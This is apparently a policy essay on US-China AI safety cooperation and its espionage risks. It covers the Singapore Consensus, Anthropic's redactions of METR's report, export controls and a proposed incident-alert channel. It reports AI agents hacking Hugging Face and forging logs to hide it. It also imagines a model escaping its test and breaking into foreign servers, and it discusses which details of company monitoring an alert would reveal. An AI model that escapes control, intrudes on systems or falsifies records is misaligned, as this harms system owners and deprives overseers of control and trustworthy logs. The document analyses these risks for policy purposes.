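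Participants at two conferences in Singapore were more optimistic about technical cooperation. The first conference, in April 2025, produced the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a list of research problems that scientists from different countries considered important. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) updated the list after the second conference, which more than 100 people from 13 countries attended on 18 and 19 May 2026.

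Unlike the 2023 Geneva meetings, the 2026 conference involved leading companies from both countries. Contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. Each side could therefore learn from the other but also risked losing information, because more of the people present could give away a company secret.

Bengio and colleagues argue that companies and countries share "areas of mutual interest" even while they compete. Boeing and Airbus exchange safety information because a crash can damage confidence in flying generally, and neither loses much of its competitive edge by doing so. For AI, Bengio and colleagues suggest cooperating on certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations. They also think developers may benefit from sharing carefully defined danger thresholds with competitors.

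The aircraft comparison works well for thresholds and incident procedures but less well for reports about what an AI system did. A crash report may identify a faulty valve without helping anyone build a faster plane, whereas a report that an agent escaped from its test environment also shows how capable the agent is. Boeing and Airbus are also based in allied countries, unlike Western and Chinese AI labs.

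The 2026 text makes an exception for "areas of sensitive intellectual property" but does not define them in its general statement of the argument. Its other recommendations suggest roughly where the boundary lies. Bengio and colleagues favor secure facilities for outside testing and hardware that would let companies or governments prove they are keeping a commitment "without exposing proprietary information". Both proposals assume that the details of models and chips stay private.

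Bengio and colleagues cite Bucknall and colleagues when they list risk evaluations as an area for mutually beneficial cooperation, but Bucknall and colleagues judged evaluations to be one of the two harder areas. The positions are compatible if the partners choose harmless subjects, such as false or biased answers, but they conflict more directly over elicitation. Bengio and colleagues want evaluation reports to document how the testers elicited a model's performance, because a score is hard to interpret without that information. This is good scientific practice, but for an unreleased model it would disclose the detail that Bucknall and colleagues consider particularly sensitive.

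The *Consensus* and the Bucknall paper share contributors, so the *Consensus* adds less independent support than its long list of contributors suggests. Bengio and Sören Mindermann, a lead writer of the *Consensus*, also co-wrote the Bucknall paper, and Bucknall contributed to the *Consensus*.

Open-weight models make a better case for joint research. Anyone can download them and remove their safeguards, so they can cause harm in any country. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. Their list of priorities includes ways to make a model forget dangerous knowledge so thoroughly that nobody can easily teach it again. American and Chinese scientists could work on this with a public model, without exposing any company's weights. The tests would need care, because one way to check such a safeguard is to try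 to retrain the model for harm. If the retraining succeeds, the scientists have made a dangerous model and learned how to make others.

### Evidence that Anthropic would not publish

At least one leading company now treats its pace of progress as a secret. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...".

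According to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's evaluators interviewed staff and saw measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each area, test scores of internal models and forecasts for a future model. He adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. A competitor could use such an analysis to decide whether to spend more on chips, data or engineers, even if the analysis didn't explain how to build anything.

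Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. But Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* does give figures for how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. The public can learn from such summaries roughly how fast the company is moving, but much less about how another company could match it.

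Small differences can matter even in a summary. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's central estimate in a private version that METR read was just below two, and the company thought exceeding two was plausible. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

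The redactions have a downside for safety, because outsiders cannot check the evidence. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". The British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade asked for the full report. Anthropic refused in its reply of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), because the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify.

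Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He accepted the reasons for not publishing the material but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

The redactions suggest that a joint US-Chinese study of how fast AI is accelerating research would be very hard to arrange, because Anthropic has declined to give a committee of the British Parliament most of the evidence that scientists would need to judge the danger. The redactions are not evidence of Chinese spying, since Anthropic says it is worried about all other developers, including American ones.

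METR's findings also strengthen RAND's argument about short leads. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. At twice the earlier pace, a six-month lead represents as much progress as a year did before, or about 8 to 18 months' worth across METR's wider range. But if Chinese laboratories speed up their research similarly, they may also rediscover a secret sooner, which would shorten the lead.

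### When a conversation counts as an export

US export rules can apply to a conversation. The Export Administration Regulations, the main rules for civilian technology, cover both products and the information needed to develop, produce or use them. An American who explains such information to a colleague in Shanghai has exported it to China. Explaining it to a Chinese citizen in California is usually a "deemed export" to China, and the speaker needs a license if sending the information to China would require one. The deemed export rule does not apply to explanations given to US citizens or permanent residents, who include many Chinese-born professors.

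The regulations exempt published information and, in line with President Reagan's 1985 directive, the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. A talk at a conference that the interested public can attend counts as publication, and a scientist may send a foreign co-author a manuscript intended for publication. Describing an unpublished company method at an invitation-only workshop does not make the method public.

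Whether the speaker needs a license depends on the technology, the country and the recipient. The control list covers the design and production of advanced chips much more clearly than methods for training AI models. A joint project to build verification into chips is therefore more likely to need a license than a discussion of human feedback, even though Bucknall and colleagues rank verification highly.

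Export controls can depend as much on the recipient as on the subject of the research. In March 2025, the Commerce Department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a partner in IDAIS's 2024 meeting, to its Entity List. Americans now need a license to give the academy almost any technology that the regulations cover, including kinds they could send to most other Chinese institutions without one.

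In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. The rule, which the government had never enforced, would have required licenses to send the unpublished weights of the most powerful models abroad.

The new rule requires licenses for advanced chips in overseas data centers that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, so it could affect a shared research cluster that Chinese companies used heavily. It also requires a license to send advanced chips to Singapore and four other countries, with an exception for many American companies. This requirement extends to related software and technology, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An American who took unpublished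 chip designs to a verification workshop in Singapore might therefore need a license even if no Chinese scientist attended.

These controls are poorly suited to information about progress. A remark that a training run failed, or that a new model will be ready in March, usually contains no instructions for developing or producing anything. An employee who told a colleague from Beijing such a thing might break a confidentiality agreement with the company, but probably not an export rule.

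## The official US-China AI talks of 2026

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments began planning to exchange some information about AI deliberately. They agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and American officials wanted laboratories in both countries to share information that could prevent cyberattacks. Officials can decide in advance what goes into such messages, which removes much of the danger of careless or unauthorized talk, such as an employee telling a Chinese colleague about a failed training run. But the recipient still learns something about the system that failed, even from a carefully written warning.

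### One meeting in Geneva

President Biden and President Xi met in California in November 2023 and agreed to hold official talks on AI. Their officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, who both worked on technology policy, led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, which also included officials responsible for science and the internet.

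The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about US restrictions on China's access to the technology. The two governments issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting. The talks probably failed largely because neither side intended to change what the other mainly complained about. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Biden left office two months later without a second round of talks.

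### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The subject came up again when President Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, but it is unclear how much they settled. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to a new round of talks. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that the leaders discussed an official dialogue but did not formalize it.

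Two events in 2026 made the talks more urgent. In April, Anthropic's Mythos model showed an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. In July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, and forged logs to hide what they had done.

On 5 September, Reuters reported that the US and Chinese governments were preparing talks devoted to AI (carried by The Jerusalem Post as *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*). A White House official denied that any AI meeting was planned for mid-September. AI then came up on 20 September during trade negotiations in New York.

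Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer represented the United States, and Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang represented China. They met at JPMorgan's headquarters, in space the bank had lent them (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Reuters' sources had thought that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Yin Hejun, China's science minister, might attend, but neither appears in accounts of the meeting. Lower-ranking teams continued the talks the next day. News reports name no AI scientist on either side, though some members of these teams may have had technical knowledge.

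The meeting posed fairly little counterintelligence risk because the four economic officials involved knew few laboratory secrets. They were also poorly placed to decide what an engineer would need to know after an AI system escaped.

Bessent proposed that the countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Greer said that chip export controls, which Beijing most wanted to discuss, were not part of the talks. The Chinese account, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI and does not mention the proposal.

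Trump and Xi accepted the idea in Washington four days later. They established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to the White House text quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The American text uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence", while the Chinese version, as summarized in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), uses "AI". The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication.

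On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That could mean comparing general procedures or discussing the much more sensitive question of how testers get the best performance out of an unreleased model. China's public summary does not list testing among the subjects, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

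Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement reveals almost nothing about either side's technology, but outsiders would find it very hard to check. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump also spoke against global AI rules, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

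### What an incident report would contain

The governments have not said publicly which incidents count, who will staff the channel or what the recipient of an alert should do. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the countries need designated contacts, a way to classify incidents and emergency procedures. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without agreed criteria, a technical accident could look like an attack.

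Suppose an unreleased American model escapes from a test in California, and its agents break into servers at a Chinese port. Washington would want Beijing to stop the agents and not mistake them for an American attack.

| Part of the report | Why Beijing needs it | What it could reveal | A safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start time and affected servers | To find the agents in its own logs | Little about Chinese servers; for American ones, which networks are weak | Chinese servers only |
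| Cause | To know that nobody ordered an attack | That an American company lost control of a model during a test | "Accident", with no account of the test |
| The AI system | To judge how fast the agents could spread | The existence and abilities of an unreleased model | "Autonomous agents" and an agreed severity level |
| Software flaws the agents used | To close them | A method of attack that works against anyone who has not fixed the flaw | The affected product at once; details after a fix exists |
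| How the company noticed | To judge whether it has found all the agents | What the company's monitors can and cannot detect | Nothing |
| Current state | To decide whether to disconnect the port | How long the company takes to regain control | "Contained" or "not contained", and when to expect the next message |

How the company noticed the escape is the easiest detail to leave out, because the port's engineers can start work without it. The software flaw is the hardest to leave out, because Beijing cannot protect the port properly without learning about a weakness that its own hackers could use elsewhere. Telling the software's maker first would help, but the port may have to disconnect some machines while it waits for a fix.

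A series of reports could reveal more than any one of them. If the alert came 40 days after the first incident began, 12 days after the second and 2 days after the third, Beijing could infer that American monitoring was improving quickly. Leaving the start times out of the reports would not prevent this, because Chinese engineers could probably find them in their own logs.

The recipient's reply can also reveal information. If Beijing asked which servers the agents had entered, Washington would learn that Chinese defenders had missed the agents. A standard reply that only confirms receipt would avoid this, and technical questions could go through a separate contact who checks them first.

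Neither government can be sure that an alert is honest. A government caught spying could use the channel to officially blame a runaway agent. The recipient could check that story against its own logs, but a skilled intruder may have altered them, as the OpenAI agents did at Hugging Face. A lack of alerts is also hard to interpret. If the United States sent six alerts in a year and China sent none, China might have safer systems, have less capable ones, or be hiding accidents.

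### A precedent from nuclear accidents

Both countries already belong to an agreement with such a template, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments negotiated after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. A country whose accident could spread dangerous radiation abroad must report the accident's time, location and nature, the type of facility, the known or assumed cause, and the general characteristics of the release. The list covers what neighbors need to protect people, but not the reactor's full design. Countries may also report accidents with nuclear weapons, where secrecy matters most, but they are not required to.

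However, the convention depends on countries being able to detect each other's accidents, which may not be possible with AI. Radiation that crosses a border sets off detectors there, as Chernobyl's did at a Swedish power station before the Soviet Union had announced the accident. Governments therefore have a reason to report accidents, since their neighbors may find out anyway. An AI agent that copies itself to a foreign server may leave no trace that anyone recognizes. The recipient of an alert would often learn more from it than it could have found out alone, which makes the alert more valuable for both safety and espionage.

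### When laboratories share information

Reuters' source described a second American idea, to ask laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information that could prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. Neither government's published summary of the September summit mentions this idea. Each laboratory would presumably police itself by finding and blocking customers who used its models in attacks. That alone would not require any information to leave the company.

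Sharing the results would be more delicate. Suppose an American laboratory discovers that hackers are using its model to write malicious software and prepares a report for a Chinese competitor. The most useful part is probably the list of accounts, internet addresses and file signatures the hackers used, because the competitor can search for them immediately. The competitor would learn little from the list about how the American model works. But if the hackers work for Chinese intelligence, they would learn from it which of their accounts the Americans had discovered. The competitor might have little choice about passing the list on, because China's intelligence law lets the state demand help.

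The hackers' prompts would let the Chinese laboratory test whether they also work on its own model. But until the American company fixed the problem, anyone with the prompts could use them to get around its model's restrictions. A description of what the model contributed to the attack would help in judging the danger, but if the model is new, it would also reveal the company's progress. The signals that exposed the hackers are the most sensitive part, as with any monitoring system. A general description of the fix, such as "we now check identity before allowing this kind of request", would be safer to share and still quite useful.

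The exchange would probably be unequal. Leading American companies mostly run their models on their own servers, where they can see what customers do. A Chinese company that releases a model's weights cannot see how people use downloaded copies, so it may have less to report even if it is sincere. The proposal is also politically awkward. Washington planned to complain about Chinese distillation in the same talks, so it would be asking American companies to help competitors it accuses of copying them.

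### Templates, delay and intermediaries

Agreed templates would protect against elicitation. If a form has no space for the model's name or the method of detection, nobody has to improvise a refusal when a foreign contact asks for them. Severity levels can also replace exact test scores if both sides define the levels in advance. Each level should cover a wide range of abilities, or the forms will reveal each side's progress.

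A description of a software flaw can wait for weeks, because it loses most of its value to an attacker once users have installed a fix, but the list of affected servers is needed quickly. If agents enter a new server every 20 minutes, a 12-hour review allows 36 more intrusions. The governments could send a few agreed facts within an hour and an explanation later.

A government office could also relay reports between the laboratories. An American company would send its full report to the office in Washington, which would remove sensitive details and pass the rest to a Chinese counterpart. The office could combine reports from several companies so that Beijing could not tell which company had the problem. It could also record Chinese follow-up questions and look for patterns in them, much as counterintelligence officers could when they questioned nuclear scientists after their trips.

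The office would be an attractive target for spies because it would hold every company's unedited reports. Companies might also report less if they feared regulation or leaks. But direct contact between engineers would be worse for counterintelligence because it would give each side's intelligence services a list of people who know about the other side's failures.

Kyle Chan of Brookings has suggested starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal no sensitive details, according to EconoTimes. Reports on incidents that are already public would be a sensible first trial, because the governments could test their reporting forms and contacts without disclosing anything new.

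### What Washington hopes to learn

In July 2026 former American officials argued that talks with China would serve US national security even if they produced no agreement. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an audience in San Francisco that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI. She wanted to know about China's successes and failures. She warned that without talks, Americans would be less able to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it", as Chow reports.

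This argument for the talks is better than the claim that they reveal nothing, because people do learn from them. But anyone who makes it also has to accept the counterintelligence critics' main point. If an American official can learn about China's failures and weaknesses by talking, a Chinese official can learn about America's. The argument may also make Chinese participants more cautious, since a former American diplomat has publicly described their candor as something to exploit.

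Which side gains more from an equally frank exchange depends on the subject, but on technical matters it is probably China. American laboratories have the more capable models and keep most of the details secret, so Chinese listeners could learn a lot from a remark about an unreleased American model. Americans can download many Chinese models, so they often don't need a meeting to find out what those models can do.

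Published model weights do not reveal who in China would decide to shut down a dangerous system, what Chinese officials fear, or how well the country's own chips work. Bessent thought China was "probably many years behind" in chips, and better information could reduce that uncertainty. Chinese officials can follow many American disputes about AI by reading congressional letters and newspapers, but Americans have fewer ways to learn what Chinese leaders are arguing about. Washington may therefore gain more than Beijing from a conversation about policy. The nuclear exchanges offer some support for this, since American experts, including Danny Stillman, learned a great deal from seeing closed Chinese sites.

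The United States can get much of this benefit by sending officials who ask good questions and know no company secrets. It would need technical advisers to judge the answers, but they could come from government or universities instead of a leading laboratory.

### Objections to the talks

The sharpest doubts about the official talks concern whether they will achieve anything. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told Lim and Kok in an interview that "in terms of actually dialling back competition, little will change". He expected companies on both sides to keep "pressing for an advantage" and thought the "security concerns aren't going away either". Harjani accepted that a notification system was easily achievable but questioned whether the governments would use it effectively.

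Communication between the two governments has failed in past crises. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A channel that works only when relations are good would fail in a crisis, and the two countries would still have exchanged names and procedures.

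Sun replies that an alert system requires only an acknowledgment that both countries are vulnerable, not "strategic mutual trust". George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, was also positive about the talks but told Lim and Kok that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built". Sun's view is more convincing for simple warnings, because each country wants to know about a runaway agent on its own networks even if it distrusts the sender. Chen's view fits the exchange of testing methods better, because both sides would have to reveal something valuable. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Regular test messages would be an easy way to start that habit and to find out early whether each side responds.

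Bessent's support for the talks only partly reversed his attack on Senator Sanders's panel in April. He told his audience on 10 November to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, and he still wanted American laboratories to keep their lead.

Espionage also caused a scandal that autumn. *The New York Times* reported that Jensen Huang, then the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had had an affair with a businesswoman whom US security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations "groundless", and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that company or national secrets had been compromised. Huang had attended the summits in Beijing and Washington, but the published allegations concerned a private relationship, not the talks.

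### China's fears about its own scientists

Beijing worries about leaks in the other direction. In February 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. Officials feared that travelers might reveal confidential information about China's progress. They also feared that the United States might detain an executive as a bargaining chip, as many in China believe happened to Meng Wanzhou, the Huawei finance chief whom Canada arrested in 2018 at American request. The advice was not a formal ban, but those who went had to report their plans beforehand and tell the authorities afterwards what they had done and whom they had met.

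In March 2025 *The Information* reported that DeepSeek had restricted some employees' foreign travel and that its parent company was holding their passports. China's counter-espionage law, as amended in 2023, allows state security authorities to stop citizens who might endanger national security abroad from leaving the country.

China's Ministry of State Security has publicized cases in which American officials allegedly recruited Chinese citizens abroad. In August 2023 it accused the CIA of recruiting an employee of a Chinese defense company who had gone to Italy to study. By the ministry's account, an American embassy official befriended him over dinners, outings and trips to the opera, and later offered him money and help moving his family to the United States. In a second case, an American official in Japan allegedly gave a Chinese student meals and gifts, paid him to help write papers,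 and passed him to a colleague who recruited him. The ministry's accounts are hard to check, and it has an interest in making foreign contacts look dangerous. But the methods are plausible, since American agencies describe the same ones in their warnings about Chinese recruiters.

China's travel advice shows that the Chinese government thinks its researchers know something worth protecting, even though Chinese companies publish many models. The advice is not evidence that any researcher had revealed a secret.

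These limits affect who can take part. If researchers from leading Chinese companies stay home while American company staff attend, the Chinese side has fewer secrets to lose and the Americans have less to learn. Chinese restrictions have not kept company researchers out of every exchange, since employees of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Location may matter, because a meeting in Singapore avoids the risk of arrest on American soil. A Chinese participant may still have to report on the meeting after returning home.
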